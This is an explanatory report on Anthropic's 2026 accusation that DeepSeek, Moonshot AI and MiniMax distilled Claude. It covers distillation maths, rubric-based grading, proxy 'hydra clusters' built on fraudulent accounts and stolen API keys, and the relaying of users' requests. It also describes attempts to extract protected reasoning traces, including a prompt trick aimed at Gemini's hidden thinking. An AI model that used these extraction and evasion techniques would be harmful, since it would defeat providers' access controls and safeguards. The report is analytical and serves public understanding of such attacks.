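# Anthropic's February 2026 accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax distilled Claude

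## The accusation and how distillation works

On 23 February 2026, the American AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of covertly using its model Claude to train their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its response) with Claude. MiniMax generated over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek just over 150,000.

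Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Researchers have practised it openly for more than a decade, and Anthropic describes it as legitimate and widely used. But Anthropic's complaint is about a large, covert effort to collect a rival's outputs for training, which it calls a "distillation attack" or "illicit distillation". A more neutral term is "distillation campaign".

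Nearly all of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Early news reports, such as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude's capabilities*, attributed the figures to the company. CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three labs, and none of them had responded publicly by the time TechInformed published its account. Anthropic released no logs or account records with the accusation, and the one prompt it published was an approximation of those it had seen. Outsiders cannot recompute the 16 million figure, which is Anthropic's count of traffic on its own service.

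In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, Anthropic attributed further distillation campaigns to seven labs based in China, including the three it had accused in February. It counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July from Alibaba, one of the four labs added.

### The companies

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, develops the Claude family of large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time. People can use Claude in a chat window or have their own software send it requests through an interface called an API. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. Any commercial use of Claude by the three labs would therefore have broken its rules, whatever they did with the answers. Anthropic has also long supported export controls, the US rules that restrict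 the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax, in Shanghai, was training a new model during its campaign, which Anthropic says it detected before MiniMax released the model. All three firms have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They also had strong models before the accusation. TechInformed placed all three among the top 15 on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, and noted that people sometimes call them China's "AI tigers".

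### Training on a teacher's answers

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer assembles a set of prompts, such as several thousand programming tasks, sends each one to the teacher model, and records the response. The developer then trains the student model on these pairs of prompts and responses, which makes the student more likely to give the teacher's response to each prompt.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and one of them becomes the next piece of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make a number called the loss smaller. For a prompt x and a recorded response made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

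L = −Σₜ log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The expression after the logarithm is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token at position t, given the prompt and the response up to that point. Suppose the response has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30, or about 3.2. Most of it comes from the third token, which the student probably wouldn't have written, so training changes the student most there. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard method when the teacher is a proprietary model such as GPT-5 or Claude. The paper computes the loss on the response alone, since the aim is to reproduce the answers and not the questions.

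The method that gave distillation its name uses more information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. In their example, an image classifier given a picture of a BMW may assign only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times larger than the one for "carrot", and the ratio carries information about how the teacher generalises. To give such small probabilities more influence on training, they divided the teacher's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature flattens the distribution.

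For a language model, the corresponding loss adds up over the whole vocabulary at each position:

L = −Σₜ Σₖ q_teacher(k | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · log p_student(k | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here k ranges over every token the teacher could have written, and q is the probability the teacher gave each one. If q is 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for all others, this formula reduces to the first. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) calls matching the distribution "soft" distillation and training on the generated text "hard" distillation.

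Hinton and colleagues showed how much a smaller network can learn from the extra probabilities. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected a single parameter, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

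A customer of Claude cannot do this because the API returns text. As Chen and colleagues point out, the teacher's parameters, internal states and full probabilities are inaccessible, which rules out methods that depend on them. If Claude completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", the customer does not learn whether "Sydney" was a close second.

Useful distillation needs no inside access, because a student model can learn from the teacher's text without seeing its probability distribution. Kim and Rush showed this for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible sentences, but there are far too many to add up. So they trained it on one sentence per input, roughly the teacher's most probable one. In German-to-English translation, that sentence held on average only 1.3% of the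 teacher's probability. Training on it still beat matching the word-by-word distributions for English to German and did about as well for Thai to English. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. The result does not settle how well the method works for a model like Claude, because translation leaves much less room for variety than open-ended conversation or programming.

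Chen and colleagues describe a known weakness of plain imitation. During training the student always continues from the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue from its own, including its mistakes, so errors accumulate over a long answer. The student also gets no examples of what to avoid. To address this, they paired each of the teacher's responses with one from the untrained student, and trained the student to prefer the teacher's. Like plain imitation, this method needs only text from the teacher. With a version of GPT-5 as the teacher and students of 3 to 14 billion parameters, it matched or beat the best existing methods in 15 of 16 comparisons.

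### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reasoning traces

Training on recorded responses is a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which an already trained model learns to reproduce example responses. An example might pair the request "Translate 'good morning' into French" with the response "Bonjour". People can write these responses by hand, but in distillation the teacher model generates them.

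Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on examples. The model tries a task, something scores the result, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. For example, a developer might have the model try a maths problem sixteen times and reinforce the five attempts that reached the right answer. A simple program can do the scoring. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a checker that reads the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the correct one.

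There is no fixed rule for scoring a letter of condolence, so a developer can use a reward model, a model that supplies the scores. It might give one draft 0.8 and another 0.3, and training then favours whatever set the first apart. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used fixed rules in the stage that trained R1's reasoning, then added learned reward models when training broadened to other kinds of request.

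A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer. For example, if a model is asked how many bags of six rolls will feed 45 people one roll each, it might write that 45 divided by 6 is 7.5, and that this must be rounded up to 8 because rolls are sold in whole bags. A distiller would want the trace because it gives the student model a method to imitate, while the answer alone gives it one token. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) cites several recent projects that fine-tuned students on a teacher's traces to improve the students' reasoning.

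The accusation covers more than copied answers. Anthropic says the labs wanted either good responses to train on directly or tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model to grade answers. Only the direct training fits the first formula above. A student model trained on Claude's grades learns Claude's judgement of which attempts were good, though it may never copy a sentence Claude wrote. Anthropic counts all of this as distillation, which is correct in the broad sense of training on another model's outputs.

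### Why companies distil their own models, and why Anthropic objects

Developers usually distil a model to get a small student that keeps most of the teacher's ability but is cheaper to run. Training can use enormous computing power, but as Hinton and colleagues noted, serving a model to many users puts much stricter limits on speed and computation. Anthropic says leading labs routinely make such smaller versions of their own models for customers.

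DeepSeek has done this in public. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that it used about 800,000 samples curated with R1 to fine-tune small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and that it also made a student from one of Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek reported that these students did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. That could lead a lab to want a stronger teacher than any it owns.

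Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission on contractual, commercial and national security grounds. It says the labs broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. It also says distillation could give a competitor abilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them. Gal Elbaz, co-founder of the security firm Oligo Security, similarly told CyberScoop that the practice in effect steals Anthropic's intellectual property, computing power and effort. On national security, Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards (training and filters) that stop a model from helping with serious harm such as bioweapons or cyberattacks. It also argues that distillation lets Chinese labs close a gap that export controls exist to preserve.

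The contractual objection depends only on the facts about the accounts, and it would hold even if the labs had gained nothing. The other objections depend on how much ability passes from teacher to student and on what is lost in the transfer. Anthropic made claims about both in February without publishing measurements.

By September, Anthropic had formally defined illicit distillation as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" that copies one model's abilities into another without the owner's permission. Only scale, secrecy and lack of permission separate this from ordinary distillation. The training uses the same formulas whether the teacher model belongs to the developer or to someone else.

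### Earlier complaints by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI complained about DeepSeek before Anthropic did. On 29 January 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" based its work on the output of OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). DeepSeek's R1 was then drawing attention as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at what DeepSeek said was a fraction of the cost. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) reported that OpenAI also told the Financial Times it had seen evidence of distillation, which breaches its terms of service. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said that OpenAI had evidence against DeepSeek, according to Nolan (2025) in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*. But OpenAI itself said it was still reviewing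 the signs. It took the complaint to Congress in a memo of 12 February 2026.

On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which reported a rise in "distillation attacks" on Google's Gemini models and described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Gemini normally gives users only a summary of its reasoning. Whoever ran this campaign tried to get the full traces by instructing Gemini that the language of the "thinking content" must match the user's. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the traces.

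The Google report makes it more credible that such campaigns happen, since a second company describes the same aim and much the same technique. It does not corroborate the case against the three labs, because Google Threat Intelligence Group blamed researchers and private companies "all over the world" without naming any. The two accounts of the method also differ in a way that matters for Anthropic's case. Google wrote of people misusing legitimate access to a model, whereas the companies Anthropic accused had no legitimate access.

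## How the labs are said to have reached Claude

### The regional and ownership rules

Anthropic's terms of service prohibit using Claude in certain regions, including China. For a time, a Chinese company could get around this by having a subsidiary in another country open the account, and Anthropic said in 2025 that companies were doing so. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China Russia Iran and North Korea* cited the Financial Times on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore used to acquire US technology.

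On 4 September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to close this route. The new rule, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), bars a company from using Claude, wherever it operates, if its ownership puts it under the control of a place where Anthropic doesn't allow its products. This includes any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. For example, if a Beijing company owns all of a Dutch holding company that owns 60% of a Singapore software firm, the Singapore firm is barred. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the change as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

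Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever their offices are. It also warned, more than five months before it accused the three labs, that such companies could distill its models to advance their own AI development.

The rule works only if Anthropic knows who its customer is. A program that sends requests to Claude identifies itself with an API key, a secret string of characters tied to an account. The key shows which account to bill, but not who wrote the request or who will read the answer.

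### Proxy services and "hydra clusters"

According to Anthropic, the three labs got past the restrictions through commercial proxy services, also called transfer stations. These resellers pass their customers' requests to Claude through accounts they control.

A proxy service first needs accounts. Anthropic says these services create thousands of them with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards. In February it said that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and startups. Anthropic says the services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals, which make the traffic appear to come from a real customer. In a separate hacking case, it found that an intruder had used a stolen key for about three weeks.

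The operator then sells access. When a customer in Hangzhou, for example, sends a prompt to the proxy service, the service forwards it to Claude from one of its own accounts and returns the answer. Anthropic sees the proxy's account and connection. The customer's next prompt may go through a different account, and some of the traffic goes through outside cloud platforms instead of Anthropic's API.

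When Anthropic bans an account, the operator replaces it with a new one. Anthropic calls this arrangement a "hydra cluster", presumably after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The operator spreads traffic over so many accounts that losing one does little damage to the service.

Anthropic says that in one case a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. It did not name the network, say which lab had used it, or say how many of those accounts are among the 24,000 in its accusation. If most of them are, many of the accounts that Anthropic linked to the three labs were also serving customers unrelated to those labs.

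Anthropic's September report describes several cases of such mixed use. One account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had Claude draft a grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Another reseller's customer, a Chinese app studio, used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps, with about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic did not report that either customer was trying to train a model, so resellers seem to have had plenty of demand from customers other than AI labs.

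The same report shows that operators recover quickly from bans. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down its relay networks. The operator was back within days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that makes its own AI models. This sharing makes it harder to tell which organisation a given request came from.

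### How many exchanges per account

Anthropic's February totals for the three labs add up as follows:

150,000 + 3,400,000 + 13,000,000 = 16,550,000 exchanges

That averages about 690 exchanges for each of the 24,000 accounts. The true average is probably slightly higher, because Anthropic gave each lab's total as a minimum.

Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, so the daily rate is unknown. Over a month, an average of 690 requests per account would be 23 a day, which one programmer could easily reach, because a coding tool that works through a task in many steps may send a new request at each step. The average would also be the same whether every account sent 690 requests or a few thousand accounts sent nearly all of them while the rest were unused or banned early.

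Some evidence suggests that the traffic was uneven across accounts. Anthropic said that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than 1,000, each handled more than 3,400 exchanges on average, about five times the overall average. The remaining accounts would then have averaged about 570. Anthropic gave no separate account numbers for DeepSeek or MiniMax.

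For some of the later campaigns, Anthropic published both the number of accounts and the period, which makes it possible to work out a daily rate:

| Campaign in Anthropic's September report | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
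| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |

The rates differ by a factor of about 150. An account sending six requests a day would look like an occasional user's, so Anthropic would have to find it by some sign other than volume. An account sending 860 a day is much easier to notice, though some heavy business users send more.

### A shell company and bought transcripts

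In September, Anthropic described routes to Claude's answers that it had not mentioned in February. It says MiniMax built its own proxy service through a shell company that has no obvious links to MiniMax and doesn't disclose who owns it. The service sells access only to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax probably set up the service to collect customers' exchanges with American models and train on them.

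The choice of models is weak evidence for that conclusion. A reseller in China might offer only American models because its customers can't easily buy them elsewhere. MiniMax's ownership would be stronger evidence, since a company that trains models could then have recorded other people's conversations with Claude. But Anthropic did not name the shell company or explain how it had linked the company to MiniMax. It also did not say when the service operated or how many exchanges it handled, so it is unclear whether any of the 13 million exchanges from February passed through the service.

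If Anthropic is right, the arrangement had an economic advantage, because the customers of a lab's own proxy service write the prompts and pay for the answers. Otherwise, the lab has to write the prompts itself and pay for the answers with its own money or someone else's.

Labs can also buy transcripts. Anthropic says that operators of proxy services often save their users' exchanges with American models without the users' knowledge or consent, and that some sell them to AI labs. It gives the example of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that was not part of the February accusation. According to Anthropic, SenseTime's training data included transcripts from outside data vendors. These users had reached Claude through other companies' apps or routing services (which pass requests on to a choice of models), and these intermediaries had logged and sold the conversations.

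A lab that buys transcripts does not need a Claude account. Anthropic can ban the intermediary, but anyone can still copy the existing transcripts. Anthropic's totals count requests that it attributes to a lab, so they could miss some of the material that labs bought.

### Passing on customers' requests

According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude. A customer would ask Moonshot's Kimi model a question, and Moonshot would allegedly forward it to Claude through a fraudulent account and return Claude's answer instead of Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, mostly to Opus, one of the more capable classes of Claude model. Most of the 5,380 accounts involved appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

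Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and used them to train its models, so the reply to each forwarded request could serve as both an answer for a customer and a training example.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was more selective. It checked incoming requests for text showing that the customer was using DeepSeek's model inside another company's coding tool, such as OpenCode or Anthropic's Claude Code. It tagged those customers and passed requests from some of them to Opus. Xiaomi instead answered its customers with its own model, saved the conversations, and later ran them through Claude to produce training data.

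Stan (2026) wrote in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Anthropic had accused all seven labs in the report of relaying customers' requests. In its case studies, Anthropic describes live relaying only for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and leaves its extent unclear. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July 2026. The 300,000 forwarded requests are about 1.3% of that, but Anthropic called them "one instance", so there may have been more. For DeepSeek, it counted over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July but didn't say how many began with a customer.

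林 (2026) explained to Taiwanese readers in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that relaying and distillation are different kinds of dependence. After distillation, the student model can answer without the teacher. A company that relays requests needs the other model for every request it relays. Relaying also makes the company's own model harder to judge, because a customer who was impressed by Kimi may have been reading Claude's answers. People can avoid this problem with an open-weight model by downloading it and testing it on their own computers. For an online service, they would need to know how the company routes requests.

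All of this concerns the months after February, so it doesn't establish that Moonshot or DeepSeek was already relaying customers' requests during the campaigns in the original accusation.

### What happened to the customers' data

People who use Kimi or DeepSeek may expect the company behind it to receive what they type. If Anthropic's account is correct, some of that data also went through the proxy network to Anthropic, an American competitor. Anthropic says that operators of such networks often keep copies.

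Some of the material was highly sensitive. According to Anthropic, a Kimi user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities. An engineer working on a system for a large state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies.

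Anthropic found credentials for a Russian government database among the requests that DeepSeek forwarded. They came from a contractor or employee handling data for an agency associated with the defence ministry. Anthropic also found work on a police system in China that used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records. Another customer had uploaded the full specifications and strategic goals of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme.

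The problem extended beyond Chinese and Russian institutions. Xiaomi's saved conversations contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Many came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, though Anthropic says it has no indication that Americans' data was exposed.

Anthropic can describe these files because it received and examined them. If its account is accepted, the examples show that sensitive data reached its systems, but they depend on its identification of both the users and the companies that forwarded the requests. Anthropic published only descriptions of the data. Publishing the records themselves would have exposed the same people again.

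Anthropic's account also leaves some doubt about whether customers knew their requests were being forwarded. Anthropic writes that Moonshot "silently" forwarded requests and that users thought they were talking to Kimi, but later in the same case study it says it does not know whether Moonshot had notified its customers. It also states that DeepSeek relayed exchanges without informing its customers, then says that the customers were "likely" unaware and that one affected company "almost certainly" did not know. Anthropic considers the practices of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi likely to conflict with privacy laws and the labs' own terms of service, but it does not specify which laws or terms.

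Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September claims, and DeepSeek did not answer a request Bloomberg sent outside office hours, according to 林. Stan reported on 22 September that neither company had commented publicly.

By then, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the routing of sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cited people with knowledge of the matter. *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a summary of the Western coverage by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, said that officials had visited both companies' offices to assess how serious the leak was. The officials were reportedly worried that the leak had exposed military, police and corporate data to the United States.

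The investigation does not confirm Anthropic's claims, because Anthropic's report prompted it. But the regulator can check the claims without relying on Anthropic by questioning the people who ran the services. According to Stan, the regulator had questioned staff at both companies and had not decided on any penalty.

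## What each lab tried to extract

For each lab, Anthropic published a count of exchanges and a short list of targets. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges make up about 79% of the total, Moonshot's 3.4 million about 21% and DeepSeek's 150,000 about 1%. Anthropic wrote that each campaign targeted Claude's most distinctive abilities, which it listed as agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. In agentic work, a model plans, uses tools such as a search engine, and acts over many steps. Anthropic's description fits Moonshot and MiniMax, but DeepSeek's list of targets includes neither coding nor tool use.

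Anthropic did not say how many exchanges went to each target, and it described only some of the intended uses. Most of what follows about how the labs would use the material in training is therefore inferred from common practice.

### DeepSeek: written-out reasoning

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. Suppose the question is which day falls 100 days after a Tuesday, and the completed response is "Thursday". Claude would write that 100 days is 14 weeks and 2 days, and that two days after a Tuesday is a Thursday. DeepSeek could then use supervised fine-tuning to train a student model to produce the reasoning and the answer when given the question.

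Reasoning produced this way is an explanation written afterwards, not a record of how Claude solved the problem. It may leave out the wrong turns and checks that a real reasoning trace contains, but its steps can still be useful for a student model to imitate. The method also lets a lab start from answers it already knows are right, such as those in a textbook. If an answer is wrong, though, Claude may write a fluent justification for it, and the student model would learn that too.

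### DeepSeek: Claude as a grader

DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Anthropic says this made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

A rubric breaks the grading of an answer into yes-or-no questions, which a model can answer more reliably than it can rate the whole answer from 1 to 10. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) notes that such ratings are inconsistent and tend to favour long or fluent answers. In *DR Tulu* (2025), each question put to the student has its own rubric of weighted criteria.

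Suppose the task is to write to a tenant whose landlord is keeping part of the deposit. The rubric might give 3 points for stating the amount, 3 for naming the damage, 2 for explaining how to dispute the decision, 1 for staying polite and 1 for keeping under 150 words. The student writes four drafts, and Claude marks which criteria each one meets. Each draft's score r is its points divided by 10.

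Training then compares the drafts with each other. A common method, which DeepSeek used for R1, calculates an advantage A for each draft:

A = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is about 0.19.

| Draft | Criteria met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amount, damage, politeness, length | 0.8 | +1.60 |
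| 2 | amount, dispute | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | damage, politeness | 0.4 | −0.53 |
| 4 | amount | 0.3 | −1.07 |

The update makes the student more likely to write the tokens of draft 1 and less likely to write those of drafts 3 and 4. Draft 2 has no effect. After many rounds, the student tends to write letters that state the amount and name the damage.

Without partial credit, all four drafts would have scored zero because none met all five criteria, and the student would have had nothing to learn from comparing them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measured this effect on a task of rewriting search queries. Scores differed within only 6.5% of groups under pass-or-fail scoring, compared with 44% under a reward that combined several graded components.

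This kind of grading can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) spent about $12 on grading for 50 training steps on a few hundred prompts. After training, 30 of 81 test answers met every criterion, up from 21. The model improved most in style, phrasing and format, but its answers still failed some factual criteria. A student trained on a rubric may therefore learn a teacher's standards of presentation sooner than its knowledge.

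DeepSeek probably did not use Claude's grades live during a training run. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, responded to the accusation in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects. He thought DeepSeek was experimenting with rubrics, and that a live run was extremely unlikely because DeepSeek's access was spread over so many accounts. The effort also appears small. If all 150,000 exchanges had been grades, with one draft per exchange and sixteen drafts per task, they would have covered about 9,400 tasks once each.

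DeepSeek could also have saved the grades and used them to train a reward model of its own, which would then score answers without any access to Claude. Or it could have used them to pick the best of its own model's answers for supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic did not say which of these it had in mind. In its September report, it said that Zhipu and Xiaomi had also used Claude to judge answers. (Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM models.)

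### DeepSeek: politically sensitive questions

Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude produce "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, such as questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. This has little to do with Claude's strengths. Chinese rules require public AI services to keep out prohibited political content, so DeepSeek would need some training of this kind whichever model it used to produce the material.

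Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether Claude rewrote the questions, the answers or both. If Claude rewrote the answers, DeepSeek could simply pair a question about a jailed dissident with a bland reply about the court system and fine-tune the student on that pair. If it also had a frank answer to the same question, it could train the student to prefer the bland one.

Rewritten questions could instead be used to keep a model from avoiding too much. A model that has learned to avoid a sensitive topic may start avoiding everything near it, such as ordinary questions about Chinese history. Harmless questions on related subjects, paired with full answers, would help teach it to answer these. They could also give the model safe subjects to steer towards.

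Anthropic published none of these prompts, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is right. Under any of these readings, the material would have changed how DeepSeek's models behave without making them much more capable.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a different list of what DeepSeek took. The list in their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), includes legal work, creative writing, agentic functions and writing with chain-of-thought drafts. The agencies say DeepSeek collected this material from several companies' models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3.

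The advisory's list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025, so answers from those two models could have gone into later versions of DeepSeek's models, but not into the original R1 or V3.

### Moonshot: agents, code and images

Moonshot's list of alleged targets is the broadest of the three. It covers agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer-use agent development, and computer vision.

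An agentic task runs as a loop. *DR Tulu* describes a research assistant in which the model chooses at each step whether to think, call a tool, cite a source or answer. If it calls a tool, a program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model chooses again. For example, Claude might investigate why a billing program charges some customers twice by searching the code for "charge", opening a file, running the tests, changing one line and running the tests again.

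A lab that keeps the full record can fine-tune a student model on Claude's reasoning and tool calls. The search results and test output stay in the example as context, because the student has to learn how to respond to them, not how to predict them. Unlike finished code, these records show what to look at first and what to do when a test fails.

A lab can check much of the coding and data analysis material automatically by running the code Claude wrote and discarding whatever fails before training on the rest. The one prompt that Anthropic published in approximate form tells Claude that it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". Anthropic did not say which lab sent such prompts, though data analysis appears only on Moonshot's list.

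A computer-use agent operates software by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. It might respond to a screenshot of a railway website and an instruction to choose the 9.40 train by clicking at a certain position. Each step yields a training example consisting of an instruction, a screenshot and an action. But Anthropic's phrase, "computer-use agent development", could also mean that Moonshot's engineers had Claude help write the software around such an agent.

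Anthropic gave no details on computer vision. The usual training example is an image with a question and an answer, such as a photographed bar chart and a table of its values. A lab with many images but few descriptions could have Claude write the descriptions.

Anthropic says Moonshot later used a more targeted approach to try to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, which Anthropic tries to protect. A real trace can include false starts and corrections that may be missing from the explanations DeepSeek requested. Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers would be very hard to train on without the traces. Anthropic did not say in February whether Moonshot had succeeded.

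Anthropic also did not say which Claude models Moonshot had used. The NSA, CISA and the FBI listed several from 2025, including Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and said Moonshot's activity had begun by mid-2025. They said the abilities Moonshot sought included software engineering and mathematics.

### MiniMax: coding agents and the 24-hour switch

MiniMax ran the largest of the three campaigns and had the shortest list of targets: agentic coding, and the use and orchestration of tools. Orchestration means deciding which tools to use and in what order. It can also mean dividing a job among several copies of a model.

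MiniMax could have used records of Claude's coding work for supervised fine-tuning, as described for Moonshot. Anthropic says that labs also wanted tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A coding task of this kind needs a program, a request and a way to check the result. A lab could have Claude remove one feature from a working program and write tests that pass only when the feature is restored. The student model then tries to restore the feature, and the tests score its attempt. A single exchange with Claude could produce a task that the student attempts hundreds of times.

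MiniMax's public account of its training also centres on such tasks. When it released M2.5, MiniMax said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning in hundreds of thousands of environments, more than 200,000 of them for coding. It said it had turned most of the tasks its own staff perform into environments, and it did not mention Claude as a source. Anthropic's account could still be true, since a company could build some tasks from its own work and have another model write more.

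Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign and says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax wanted the newest Claude model and had a system that could use it almost at once. The speed alone is unremarkable, because a program can usually switch models by changing a name in its requests, and many legitimate customers also move quickly to a new release.

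Anthropic named neither the Claude model nor the one MiniMax was training. It said it had watched the campaign through to the launch of MiniMax's model, so that model must have come out by 23 February 2026. M2.5 is one candidate. *MiniMax unveils M2.5 model to rival Anthropic, OpenAI* (Shah, 2026) reported its release on 13 February, and Claude Opus 4.6 had come out a week earlier, according to VentureBeat. If these are the two models, MiniMax had about a week to collect answers from Opus 4.6, filter them, train on them and test the result, so most of the Claude material in M2.5 would have come from older versions.

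An earlier pair of releases, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and MiniMax's M2.1 in December, also fits. The US agencies date MiniMax's collection to late 2025 and say MiniMax used it to improve "its M2 model". The original M2 came out in late October, but the agencies' list of teacher models includes Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November. They may therefore have meant the whole M2 series, which includes M2.1. The published evidence is not enough to tell which pair Anthropic meant.

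Some of the redirected traffic may have come from testing or everyday programming. MiniMax's announcement of M2.5 compares it with Opus 4.6 inside two coding tools, Droid and OpenCode. MiniMax says it ran its coding benchmarks on its own infrastructure, but it does not say how it got the Opus figures. If it tested Opus itself, it would have sent Claude a burst of coding tasks soon after Opus 4.6 was released. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also say MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming. Anthropic's count does not separate these uses from the collection of training data.

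### Why the number of exchanges is a poor measure

An exchange can be a short grade or one step in a long programming job. In an agentic task, the software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds s tokens, the tenth request carries about 10s tokens and the fiftieth about 50s. Over n steps, the model processes

s + 2s + … + ns = s · n(n + 1)/2 tokens

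The finished record contains only n · s tokens. For a task of 50 steps, the model therefore processes about 25 times as much text as the record contains.

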